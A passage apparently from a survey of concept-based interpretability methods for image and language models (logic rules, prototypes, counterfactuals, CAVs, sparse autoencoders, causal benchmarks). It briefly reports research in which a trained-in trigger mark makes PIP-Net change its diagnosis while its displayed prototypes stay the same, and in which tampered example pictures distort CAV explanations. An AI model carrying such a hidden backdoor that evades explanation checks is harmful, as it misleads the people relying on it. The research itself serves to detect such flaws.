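VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT in the first two tasks, but no explanation helped people with the foxes. The explanations in this study highlighted regions of photos and did not include IF-THEN rules for classes. The results therefore support testing which regions activate a feature, but they don't show that people benefit from rules.

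### Rules over a layer of concepts

A rule about a concept bottleneck model's answer can use the names of the model's concepts. But if the label predictor is a small network rather than a weighted sum, a user cannot read the rule from its weights. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) introduces a label predictor that relies on few concepts and lets an algorithm extract logical formulas from it.

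For each class, the relevance γⱼ of concept j is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that leave it. The concepts then compete for shares:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / [exp(γ₁/τ) + … + exp(γₖ/τ)].

The constant τ controls how strongly the largest relevance dominates. The network divides each concept's share by the largest share and multiplies the concept's value by the result. Training minimises the classification error plus λ times the entropy of the shares, −(α₁ log α₁ + … + αₖ log αₖ). The entropy is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all the shares are equal, so this penalty pushes the network to use few concepts.

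Suppose the relevances for "zebra" are 3 for stripes, 3 for hooves and 1 for grass, with τ = 1. The shares are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Divided by the largest share, they become 1, 1 and 0.14. The method drops concepts below 0.5, so it drops grass. It then rounds the values of the remaining concepts to 0 or 1 and lists the combinations that occur in the data, with the network's output for each. If the network outputs "zebra" only for stripes = 1 and hooves = 1, the formula is "stripes AND hooves". When several combinations lead to "zebra", the method joins them with OR and simplifies the result.

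Rounding can hide differences that matter to the network, because values of 0.6 and 0.95 both become 1. The formula is also untested on combinations of concepts that may never occur in the data. Barbiero and colleagues therefore measured how often their formulas agreed with the network. They also trained on five different parts of the data and measured how consistently the same concepts appeared in the formulas.

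| Task | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Ordinary network | Agreement of formulas with network | Consistency of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 28.8% |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.5% | 85.6% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 46.3% |
| Odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 35.5% |

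The first three columns of figures give accuracy. The entropy-based network was about as accurate as an ordinary one and much more accurate than a decision tree on two of the tasks. The accuracies on CUB, the bird dataset, are far higher than those in most papers that use it, so only the comparison within that row is informative.

For intensive care, the formulas disagreed with the network about one time in five, which is a lot for a medical explanation. The low consistency is a more general problem, because a doctor who received a new formula after each retraining might see different concepts each time, even though the accuracy had barely changed.

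### Rules written for each input

A single formula for a varied class can become long. The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) describe in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, constructs a separate rule for each input. It builds on concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector as well as a value between 0 and 1. For each class, one small network computes from a concept's vector whether the concept appears in the rule as it is or with a NOT, and a second network computes whether it appears at all. DCR then calculates the answer by applying this rule to the concepts' values.

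In the paper's example, the concepts are "soft", "round" and "yellow". The rule for "banana" is "NOT round AND yellow", which omits "soft" because it is irrelevant. Suppose an object has the values 0.8 for soft, 0.1 for round and 0.9 for yellow. "NOT round" is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. DCR computes AND as the smallest of the values, and both are 0.9 here, so the score for "banana" is 0.9.

DCR produces a counterfactual by reversing the values of the concepts in the rule, from most to least relevant, until the prediction changes. If "yellow" comes first, its value falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and so does the score for "banana". The counterfactual is "if it were not yellow, it would not be a banana".

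On artificial tasks with known rules, DCR recovered the rules almost without error. When adding two handwritten digits, it was right 97.4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.2 to 98.0 per cent for systems given the rules of addition in advance. The rules it extracted also helped to explain mistakes. In one case, the rule was correct and the label in the dataset was wrong.

These results show that DCR applies its rules exactly, but they don't explain why it chose a rule for a particular input. The two rule-writing networks take the concept vectors as input, and these can contain more information than the concepts' names suggest. DCR might label a yellow object "banana" using the rule "yellow" and a green object "banana" using the rule "NOT yellow", and both rules would hold. Barbiero and colleagues can join the rules for all training inputs with OR to get an overview of a class, but they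 acknowledge that this overview may not match the model's exact reasoning.

*CLMN* (2025) uses the same two kinds of network to build concept rules for text. According to the paper, a classifier based only on these rules would perform badly because it would not use all the information in the text's vectors.

### Trees and rules built from prototypes

A rule can also refer to typical examples, or prototypes, when nobody has named the concepts. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) presents ProtoTree, a decision tree with one prototype at each fork. A photo follows one branch if some part of it resembles the prototype and the other if no part does. Each leaf, or end point, gives a prediction.

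In an invented example, a decision tree classifies a photo of a red-headed woodpecker. The prototype at the first fork is a black and white wing, which the photo matches with a value of 0.9, so the path takes the "present" branch. The second prototype, a red head, matches with 0.8, so the path takes the "present" branch again. The third, a striped back, matches with only 0.1, so the path takes the "absent" branch and ends at the leaf "red-headed woodpecker". The user can read the path as the rule "if there is a black and white wing, a red head and no striped back, then red-headed woodpecker". The path also shows that without the red head, the photo would have taken the other branch at the second fork.

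During training, a photo takes every branch to some degree, because training needs gradual changes. The leaf in the example has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65, and the other leaves share the remaining 0.35. Reading only the strongest path is therefore accurate when the matches are clear, but misleading when many are close to 0.5.

ProtoTree uses about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and was more accurate at classifying birds and cars. Five trees combined came close to the accuracy of the best ordinary networks with fewer prototypes than one ProtoPNet, but the user has to read five paths.

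In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) extract rules from a trained network's activations on image patches, without changing the network. Using images from inside the digestive tract, they cluster the activation vectors of patches from normal and abnormal images separately, which gives a few prototypes of each kind. They then describe how similar a new patch is to each prototype as low, medium or high.

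Terms such as "medium" and "high" are fuzzy, meaning that a similarity value can belong partly to two of them. If "medium" is centred at 0.5 and "high" at 0.9, a similarity of 0.7 belongs half to each. An extracted rule might be "if the similarity to abnormal prototype 6 is high and the similarity to normal prototype 1 is low, then abnormal". The user sees each prototype as a patch from a real training image.

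For one collection of images from swallowed camera capsules, the method produced 35 rules with at most six conditions each. The rules scored 0.80 at telling abnormal images from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe on the same activations scored 0.83. On a second collection, both scored 0.99. These figures are for a network trained on images of the digestive tract. The rules trailed the probe by more when the network was trained on everyday photos.

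The rules also helped to find faults in artificial images. About 10 per cent of patches in real polyp images were closest to one polyp prototype, but none of the patches from one image generator were. A single quality score would not have shown that this type of patch was missing.

A doctor might still misread the word "abnormal" in such a rule, because training for the classification tasks counted every patch of an abnormal image as abnormal, including patches of healthy tissue. An "abnormal" prototype may therefore show something that often appears near a lesion rather than the lesion itself. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis have not yet tested the rules with clinicians.

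### Counterfactuals in activations and in inputs

The rules above summarise how a network behaves, but a user with one wrong prediction often wants to know what would have corrected it. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, search for the answer along concept activation vectors. They start with the activation vector h(x) of a misclassified photo and a list of CAVs, v₁ to vₖ. They then look for small amounts a₁ to aₖ such that

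g(h(x) + a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ)

gives the right class, where g stands for the layers above. The concepts with the largest amounts form the explanation.

Suppose a network classifies a photo of a zebra as a horse, and the horse logit is 1 higher than the zebra logit. A step of length 1 towards the concept "stripes" changes the difference by 2 in favour of the zebra, while a step of the same length towards "grass" changes it by 0.5. The logits are equal after a step of 0.5 towards stripes or 2 towards grass. Stripes require the shorter step, so the explanation is that the photo had too little of that concept, perhaps because the stripes were faint.

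Abid and colleagues trained networks on data with a known misleading correlation. They report that the method needed only one misclassified photo to identify the correlation as the cause of the error. They also applied the method to two medical tasks, and clinicians confirmed some of its findings about biases and mistakes.

This kind of counterfactual changes only the activations, so it takes little compute and requires no new photo. But the resulting activation vector may not match that of any real photo, and the explanation depends on how well each CAV represents its concept. The test also begins partway through the network, so it can show that more "stripes" in the activations would have corrected the answer, but not why the lower layers failed to detect the stripes in the photo.

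A user of a bottleneck model can produce a counterfactual by changing the named concepts by hand, but some combinations of values, such as "no wings" with "black wings", make no sense. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trains a bottleneck model together with a generator that proposes a changed list of concepts for a different class, so the user doesn't have to search for one. Such a change tests only the step from concepts to answer, so setting "striped" to zero will not reveal whether its value really reflects the savanna in the background.

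StylEx, which Google researchers published in 2021, tests the whole classifier by changing its input image. It trains an image generator using information from the classifier. The generator has many internal settings, each of which can control a visual attribute. StylEx looks for the settings that change the classifier's output most, and a person names each attribute by comparing images before and after the change. Unlike the method of Abid and colleagues, StylEx can find attributes that nobody had listed, and it shows the user a picture of the change.

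For text, a language model can do the editing. It might rewrite "The room was far too expensive, but the staff were lovely" as "The room was good value, and the staff were lovely". If the predicted rating rises, the complaint about price probably mattered. However, the edit also replaced "but" with "and", so the classifier might have responded to that change. Benchmarks such as CEBaB and LIBERTy test explanations against pairs of texts that differ in a known concept.

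The result of editing an input applies to the whole network and to something a person can inspect, but it is only as reliable as the editor. An editor that removes a zebra's stripes might also blur its outline, and then either change could have caused the new label.

### One set of edits for three kinds of explanation

*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents UnCLE, which uses edited inputs to produce attributions, rules and counterfactuals. UnCLE does not need the network's activations, so it also works for commercial models whose users can see only the outputs. It adapts existing methods that explain a single prediction by changing words or small groups of pixels and observing the output.

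UnCLE first lists the concepts in the input and turns each into a predicate. For a photo, the segmentation model SAM finds the objects. For a film review, a language model proposes concepts such as "the plot is exciting". UnCLE then generates random lists of ones and zeros and uses a generative model to produce an input matching each list. For text, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes a sentence that has the required concepts and lacks the others. For photos, the image generator Blended Latent Diffusion replaces an object with background.

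Suppose a photo shows a zebra, a tree and a jeep. The list (1, 0, 1) stands for a version without the tree. The network under study classifies each version, and an existing method learns from the lists and the outputs:

- LIME fits a weighted sum to the outputs, which gives an attribution for each concept. Kernel SHAP does the same with weights that estimate Shapley values.
- Anchors searches for a set of conditions under which the output almost always stays the same, such as "if the zebra is present, then zebra".
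- LORE fits a decision tree and reads both a rule and a counterfactual from it, such as "without the zebra, jeep".

The explanations are wrong if the editor ignores its instructions, so Liu and colleagues checked the edits first. They used ten edits per sentence for 250 sentences from each of four text datasets, and ten edits per photo from a collection with labelled objects. Other models checked whether each result had the required concepts. The reported average accuracy was 96.8 per cent, although the separate figures for the two chosen editors range from 94.7 to 98.1 and average 97.2. The check covered only the concepts in the instructions, so an edit that removed the jeep and also darkened the zebra would have passed.

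They then compared the four methods with and without UnCLE on two text classifiers, three image classifiers and a model that answers questions about images. They report that UnCLE improved fidelity, the match between explanation and model, by an average of 56.8 per cent, a relative gain that combines different measures. Coverage rose by 11.2 percentage points for Anchors and 9.5 for LORE, and precision rose by 13.0 and 10.6 points respectively. Some relative gains are large because the starting values were low. For example, the coverage of the Anchors rules for one classifier of film reviews rose from 3.9 to 24.5 per cent.

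For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the team removed the most important parts of the input and measured how far the probability of the original output fell. It fell about 16 points more on average with UnCLE. This comparison may favour UnCLE, because removing one whole object can change more of a photo than removing one small group of pixels.

A fairer comparison tested UnCLE against four earlier methods that also used concepts. Each explanation was used to predict whether the model would give the same output for a changed input. UnCLE's combined explanations were right 87 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 85 per cent for the other methods.

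The user study had 18 participants, all graduate students with experience in machine learning. They saw a photo, the classifier's output and an explanation, then predicted the outputs for five edited versions of the photo. Some explanations were UnCLE's rules or counterfactuals, and others were attributions from an earlier concept-based method called EAC. Participants answered "yes" if they expected the same output in one task, or a different output in the other.

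| Task | Share of "yes" answers, EAC | Share of "yes" answers, UnCLE | "Yes" answers that were right, EAC | "Yes" answers that were right, UnCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same output (rules) | 57.0% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Different output (counterfactuals) | 29.3% | 36.1% | 82.8% | 97.0% |

With counterfactuals, participants predicted changes more often and were wrong less often, which is encouraging. But the team kept only students who had followed a deliberately counter-intuitive explanation in a screening test, so the results apply to people who trust explanations and may not hold for users who also rely on their own judgement. The two conditions also differed in the method and the form of the explanation, so the study cannot show that rules and counterfactuals help more than attributions from the same method would.

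In most of the image tests, a concept was a segment of the photo, such as a person or a vehicle. Such an explanation can show that a zebra mattered, but not whether its stripes or its shape did. Liu and colleagues give an example that uses attributes such as colour and texture, where the editor changes an object's appearance without removing it, but their main figures don't measure how well this works.

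The results depended only moderately on the choice of editor. With Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller language model, 91 to 92 per cent of the text edits followed the instructions, and the fidelity of the explanations for a film-review classifier fell from 92.6 to 90.3 per cent. A second image generator gave almost the same fidelity as the first. These tests would not reveal a bias that all the editors share, such as a tendency to write positive reviews in a more formal style. Liu and colleagues suggest using several editors, which reduces the influence of any one of them but does not remove a shared bias. Editing also takes time. With LIME, explaining one photo took about 12 seconds instead of 2.

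## Whether a feature means what its name or picture suggests

The evidence for what a feature means depends on the method. For a concept vector, it is a set of example pictures and a classifier that can tell them from other pictures. For a neuron in a concept bottleneck, it is agreement with concept labels. A prototype usually comes with a picture of a training patch, and a sparse autoencoder's latent comes with the inputs that activate it most and a label that fits them. A feature can have all the evidence its method requires and still not mean what its name or picture suggests. For instance, the example pictures for a "stripes" vector may also share a colour, or the network may match two patches for a reason that no person can see.

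A stricter test changes one property of an input and leaves the rest unchanged. If a unit means "striped belly", its value should fall when the stripes disappear and stay the same when the beak changes. Such pairs of inputs are hard to make, so much of the evidence is less direct.

### Concept vectors and their example pictures

One user might define "striped" with photos of fabrics and another with photos of animals, and the two could get different explanations of the same network. According to *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2023 that the choice of example dataset profoundly affects concept-based explanations, including those of concept bottleneck models. Adding more random pictures reduces the sampling noise in a TCAV score, but it cannot remove a bias that all the concept examples share.

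Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call one form of this bias entanglement, meaning that a CAV represents another concept as well as the one in its name. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to a layer's activation vector and redness adds (0, 1). If 80 per cent of the striped examples and 20 per cent of the random pictures are red, the difference between the two averages is (1, 0.6). If a class's logit depends only on redness, with the gradient (0, 2), the sensitivity to "striped" is 1.2 for every photo. The TCAV score is therefore 1, although stripes have no effect on the logit.

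The classifier's accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because redness helps to separate the examples. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts and checking whether the similarities make sense. When they did this for an earlier study of melanoma, they found that entangled concepts made the TCAV results impossible to interpret. The choice of pictures without the concept also substantially affected what a CAV meant.

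A CAV's meaning can also change from layer to layer. Let f compute the activations of a later layer from those of an earlier one. The CAVs v₁ and v₂ for the two layers are consistent if, for every input with activations a,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂.

With one neuron per layer and f(a) = ReLU(a − 1), increasing a from 2 to 3 raises the later neuron from 1 to 2, but increasing a from 0 to 1 leaves it at 0. No single v₂ matches both changes, so the two layers' CAVs for "striped" cannot have the same effect on all inputs. Nicolson and colleagues therefore advise computing CAVs for several layers instead of treating one layer's result as a fact about the whole network.

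A CAV can also depend on position, because a convolutional network's activation vector has separate entries for each place on the grid, and so does the CAV. If the stripes are always on the left of the example pictures, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Mapping the CAV's weights over the grid can reveal this. A user can also use the effect deliberately by learning one CAV for stripes on the left and another for stripes on the right, then testing whether the class score responds equally to both.

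A careful user can look for all three problems, and Nicolson and colleagues don't conclude that people should stop using CAVs. Deliberate tampering is harder to notice. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) showed that subtle changes to the example pictures can make an important concept appear irrelevant, or the reverse.

### Prototypes and visible likeness

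ProtoPNet's explanations assume that image parts with similar vectors also look alike to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption and its converse on CUB, a collection of bird photos.

In one experiment, researchers altered correctly classified photos by amounts too small for a person to see, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Before one photo was altered, ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photo. Afterward, it matched the prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity, but still predicted the same species.

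Noise of this kind has to be designed, so the result implies less about ordinary use. The other experiment used a fault that could arise by accident, for example when a collection combines photos from several sources. The team compressed the photos of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and trained new networks on the mixture. The matches looked sensible when the test photos were compressed, but the similarities dropped sharply and accuracy fell when the team used the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The networks had evidently learned to use the traces of compression, but the explanations showed only parts of birds. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where a user would find it harder to spot a senseless match. They see their results as a reason for caution, not as an argument against prototypes, and report that adversarial training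 and data augmentation make the matches more robust but reduce accuracy somewhat.

Examples cannot show how common such failures are, so Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced two scores that use CUB's labels for 15 body parts. In each test photo of a prototype's class, they draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around the best match and list the body parts inside it. A prototype is consistent if the same part, such as the beak, is in the box in at least 80 per cent of these photos. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the average share of photos in which the list of parts stays the same after the team adds random noise.

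The table shows results with ResNet-34 as the underlying image network.

| Design | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| ProtoPNet with revised training | 52.9% | 66.3% | 82.3% |
| The same with two further repairs | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

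Across five image networks, only 15.1 to 31.6 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, so most did not stand for a single body part, even if their pictures suggested otherwise. In Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes consist of several pieces that can shift relative to one another, 39.9 to 61.4 per cent were consistent.

Huang and colleagues scored 56.5 to 72.0 per cent. With ResNet-34, more than half of their gain came from revised training, which includes a different similarity measure and a penalty that keeps the prototypes of a class apart. One further fix makes each prototype count only towards its own class. In ProtoPNet, a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing is supposed not to respond to the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow, and this requirement disturbs the match. The other fix keeps deep layers aligned with early ones, where each grid position still corresponds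 to a small area of the photo.

These are large improvements, but the scores measure only where a prototype matches. A consistent prototype on the wing might respond to the wing's colour, its pattern or its outline. A 72-by-72-pixel box also covers about a tenth of a standard photo, so it can contain several body parts. Even after the repairs, slight noise changed the list of parts in more than a quarter of cases.

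### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

Huang and colleagues found that more accurate designs generally had more consistent prototypes. But Baniecki and Biecek give a strong counterexample to the idea that high accuracy is a sign of meaningful prototypes. They worked with ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer. Like ProtoPNet, it replaces each learned prototype with the closest patch from the training photos. They instead took the closest patches from photos of cars, or of bird species outside the training set, and then trained the classifier further. The table shows the model's accuracy in classifying birds.

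| Image network | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Using car prototypes lowered the bird-classification accuracy of the two stronger networks by only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Some matches have a visible basis, such as a bird's eye and a headlight, or a black wing and a black car door, but others look arbitrary. Accuracy probably stayed high because a prototype is just a point in activation space. A photo's similarities to 2,000 varied points describe its position in that space in detail, and the final layer can use them to classify birds whatever the points depict.

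This shows that a model's accuracy is no evidence that its prototypes are meaningful, though it doesn't prove that ProtoViT's original prototypes are meaningless. Anyone who saw a whole car beside a bird would be suspicious, but a person who sees only small patches may find a resemblance after the fact, as with the headlight and the eye.

PIP-Net avoids this substitution because it has no projection step, and its first training stage addresses the gap between vector similarity and visual similarity. But Baniecki and Biecek found that someone who controls the training can make PIP-Net change its diagnosis when an image carries a small mark, while the displayed prototypes stay nearly the same. PIP-Net can abstain in principle, but in their tests, versions trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays treated about 65 per cent of bird photos as familiar and never abstained.

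They argue that concept bottleneck models resist the substitution because labels tie each neuron to its concept during training. They did not test this experimentally, and the labels make that tie less secure than it seems. Nicolson and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which some bottleneck models predicted a concept from parts of the image far from the relevant object.

### Latents compared with human labels

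Discovered features have no labels or stored pictures to fix their meaning. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested them against existing human labels for bird attributes in the CUB photos and for objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photos. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2.

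A single latent may cover only some cases of a concept. Suppose 100 photos show a striped belly. One latent is active on 50 photos, 45 of them with striped bellies, and a second is active on 50 others, 40 of them with striped bellies. Their F1 scores are 0.60 and 0.53. If activity in either latent counts as a detection, the two together cover 85 of the 100 cases with 15 false alarms, and their F1 is 0.85. The matching method starts with the latent that best fits the label, sets aside the cases it covers, and then looks for the latent that best fits the rest. It stops after three latents, or earlier if F1 no longer rises.

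Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did for every type of SAE. Linear probes trained on the labels still matched them much better than any of the SAEs did, so the activation vectors contained more information about the named attributes than the latents isolated.

A latent that matches "striped belly" might still respond to something that usually appears with a striped belly. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping its pose and background. For COCO, they removed one kind of object from each scene. They discarded failed edits using automatic checks and manual inspection.

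Their score compares the change in the group matched to the new attribute with the change in the group matched to the old one:

score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed).

Each Δ is the share of image pairs in which the group switches on minus the share in which it switches off. If the "spotted" group switches on in 40 per cent of the pairs and off in 5 per cent, while the "solid" group switches on in 10 per cent and off in 30 per cent, the score is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. Latents unaffected by the edits score 0.

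Large SAEs often did worse on this test even when they matched the labels better. With TopK SAEs on birds, label matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger SAE has more latents that can fit a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, although the best size varied with the type of SAE and the photos. Their largest SAE was small compared with those other researchers use, which have tens of thousands of latents. The test also cannot assess a latent for a property that nobody labelled.

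### Trained features against random ones

A measure of meaning should give a trained SAE a much higher score than a random one. Klotz and colleagues found that trained SAEs scored clearly higher on the edited images than an untrained SAE and random activations, which both scored near zero. Agreement with human labels also separated trained SAEs from these baselines. A popular measure of monosemanticity, based on how similar the images that activate a latent are, barely distinguished them. Its inventors designed it for single latents, but Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole SAEs.

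For language models, the usual measures fail comparable tests. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, automatic labels predicted the latents' activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

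The likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time. A latent that is active whenever "room" appears is easy to label, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. Latents from the random copies did tend to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

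In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. One baseline used random, fixed directions for the latents. Another used random, fixed encoder weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. A third let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives their main results, mostly for the language model Gemma-2-2B.

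| Measure | Trained SAEs | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detection of known concepts by a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is strong evidence against using these measures to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. It is weaker evidence that trained latents are meaningless, because the baselines could still learn. With random directions, the encoder can learn when each latent should be active. The limit of 0.8 also lets directions move well toward a learned feature. A direction that combines 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a feature at right angles to it has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

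In a second experiment, which tested the latents themselves, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, every type explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the true directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none.

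Reconstruction can therefore be accurate even when most of the directions are wrong. How far this applies to a real network depends on whether its activations resemble the artificial ones, which consist of independent straight directions.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts correspond to smooth curves or surfaces, known as manifolds, rather than to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B for temperatures, colours, years and days of the week. The activations formed manifolds on which neighbouring points had similar meanings, and the days lay around a circle. When the team gradually moved an activation vector from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

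An SAE can represent such a circle with a few latents that are active for every day and whose strengths give the position on the circle, or with latents that each cover one stretch, such as Wednesday. The five types of SAE in the study produced a mixture of the two, with many partly redundant latents. Among the latents that represented years, some responded to the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

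The label "Wednesday" on one of these latents may be accurate, but it omits the order of the days, which only the whole group represents. There are also many ways to divide a circle into stretches. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why two SAE training runs often find different latents.

They tried to recover the groups from patterns of activity. Let sᵢ be 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not. They fitted a model borrowed from physics, in which the probability of a pattern s is proportional to

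exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they avoid each other, after allowing for the other latents. Latents that act as shared coordinates have positive values, and latents for separate stretches have negative ones, so strong values of either sign suggest a group.

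The method found groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and an unexpected group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not recover the known groups. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method a workaround, because many latents take part in more than one pattern.

### The units with the best-supported meaning

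The evidence that a feature means what its name or picture suggests is strongest for concepts that people have labelled in many examples, and for visible properties of birds and everyday objects. On photos of these, probes trained on the labels matched human judgement better than any group of SAE latents did. Concept bottlenecks have similar support, but in Koh and colleagues' experiment all photos of a species had the same labels, so a neuron could match the labels by responding to the species instead of the attribute.

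Tests with edited photos show that groups of SAE latents in image networks respond to the right change more often than chance, at least in SAEs of moderate size. For prototypes, the evidence is mainly about location. In the best designs Huang and colleagues tested, a little over half to nearly three quarters of prototypes each stay reliably on one part of a bird. The meaning of latents in language models is less certain, because the scores researchers usually cite for it are almost as high for random baselines.

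## Whether the network relies on the feature or merely contains it

A probe can read a concept from a network's activations even when the concept has no effect on the output. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels by their shape and ignores the ground. In a collection of 100 photos, 45 of the 50 cows stand on grass and 45 of the 50 camels stand on sand. One neuron in the last layer is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. A probe for "grass" that reads only this neuron is right for 90 photos, although replacing the grass with sand would not change the neuron's value. A probe that reads the same neuron would do no better than guessing on a second collection, where half of each animal's photos show grass.

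TCAV can produce the same error, as with the "striped" vector that also captured redness. Here the neuron's activation averages 0.9 in photos with grass and 0.1 in photos with sand, so a step along the CAV for "grass" raises the cow logit and the TCAV score is 1.

### The causal effect of a concept

A more direct test changes the grass and nothing else. Goyal and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2019, the causal concept effect, which is the average change in a network's output when only the concept changes. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, write it as

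CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where f(X) is the output for an input X and E is the average over inputs. The term do(C = c) means that someone sets the concept C to the value c, instead of selecting inputs that already have that value. In the first collection, the average output for "cow" is 0.8 higher in photos with grass than in photos with sand. If someone edited the ground in every photo, the difference would be 0.

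The effect on a single input is the output for the changed version minus the output for the original. If adding a complaint about price lowers the predicted probability of a good rating from 0.8 to 0.5 in one review and from 0.6 to 0.5 in another, the effects are −0.3 and −0.1, and the average is −0.2.

Real data rarely contain such pairs. A hotel guest writes one review of a stay, not a second one that is identical except for the complaint. Guests who complain about the price may also complain more often about dirty rooms, so comparing different guests' reviews mixes the effects of the two complaints.

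### Benchmarks with changed texts

CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, pairs restaurant reviews with versions that people edited to change one of four concepts. Explanation methods are judged by how well they predict the resulting change in a model's output. Toker and colleagues report that many popular methods did badly on CEBaB, often no better than a simple baseline that looks up another review with the required concepts. They also note that the reviews are short, the concepts have only simple relationships, and a human edit only approximates the text that would have existed if the concept had been different.

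Their own benchmark, LIBERTy, generates the pairs from an explicit causal model. For each dataset, they chose at least eight concepts, specified which ones influence which, and wrote an equation that computes each concept's value from its influences and a random number. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then writes a text from these values, a template and invented details about the writer. To make the second text in a pair, they change one concept's value, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. The random numbers, the template and the writer's details stay the same.

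The models predict the risk of violence at work from interviews with nurses, the disease from forum posts about symptoms, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements. Toker and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on these three datasets, and used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without further training.

They compared eight explanation methods, five of which use matching. To estimate the effect of a headache, for example, a matching method finds an existing post that mentions a headache and is otherwise as similar as possible to the original, then compares the model's outputs for the two. The table shows the seven methods that explain single predictions. The error distance measures how far the estimated effects are from the reference effects, with 0 meaning they are identical. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly ranks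 the effects of two concept changes, so random rankings would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on the predicted concepts themselves | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
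| Matching with an encoder not trained for the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
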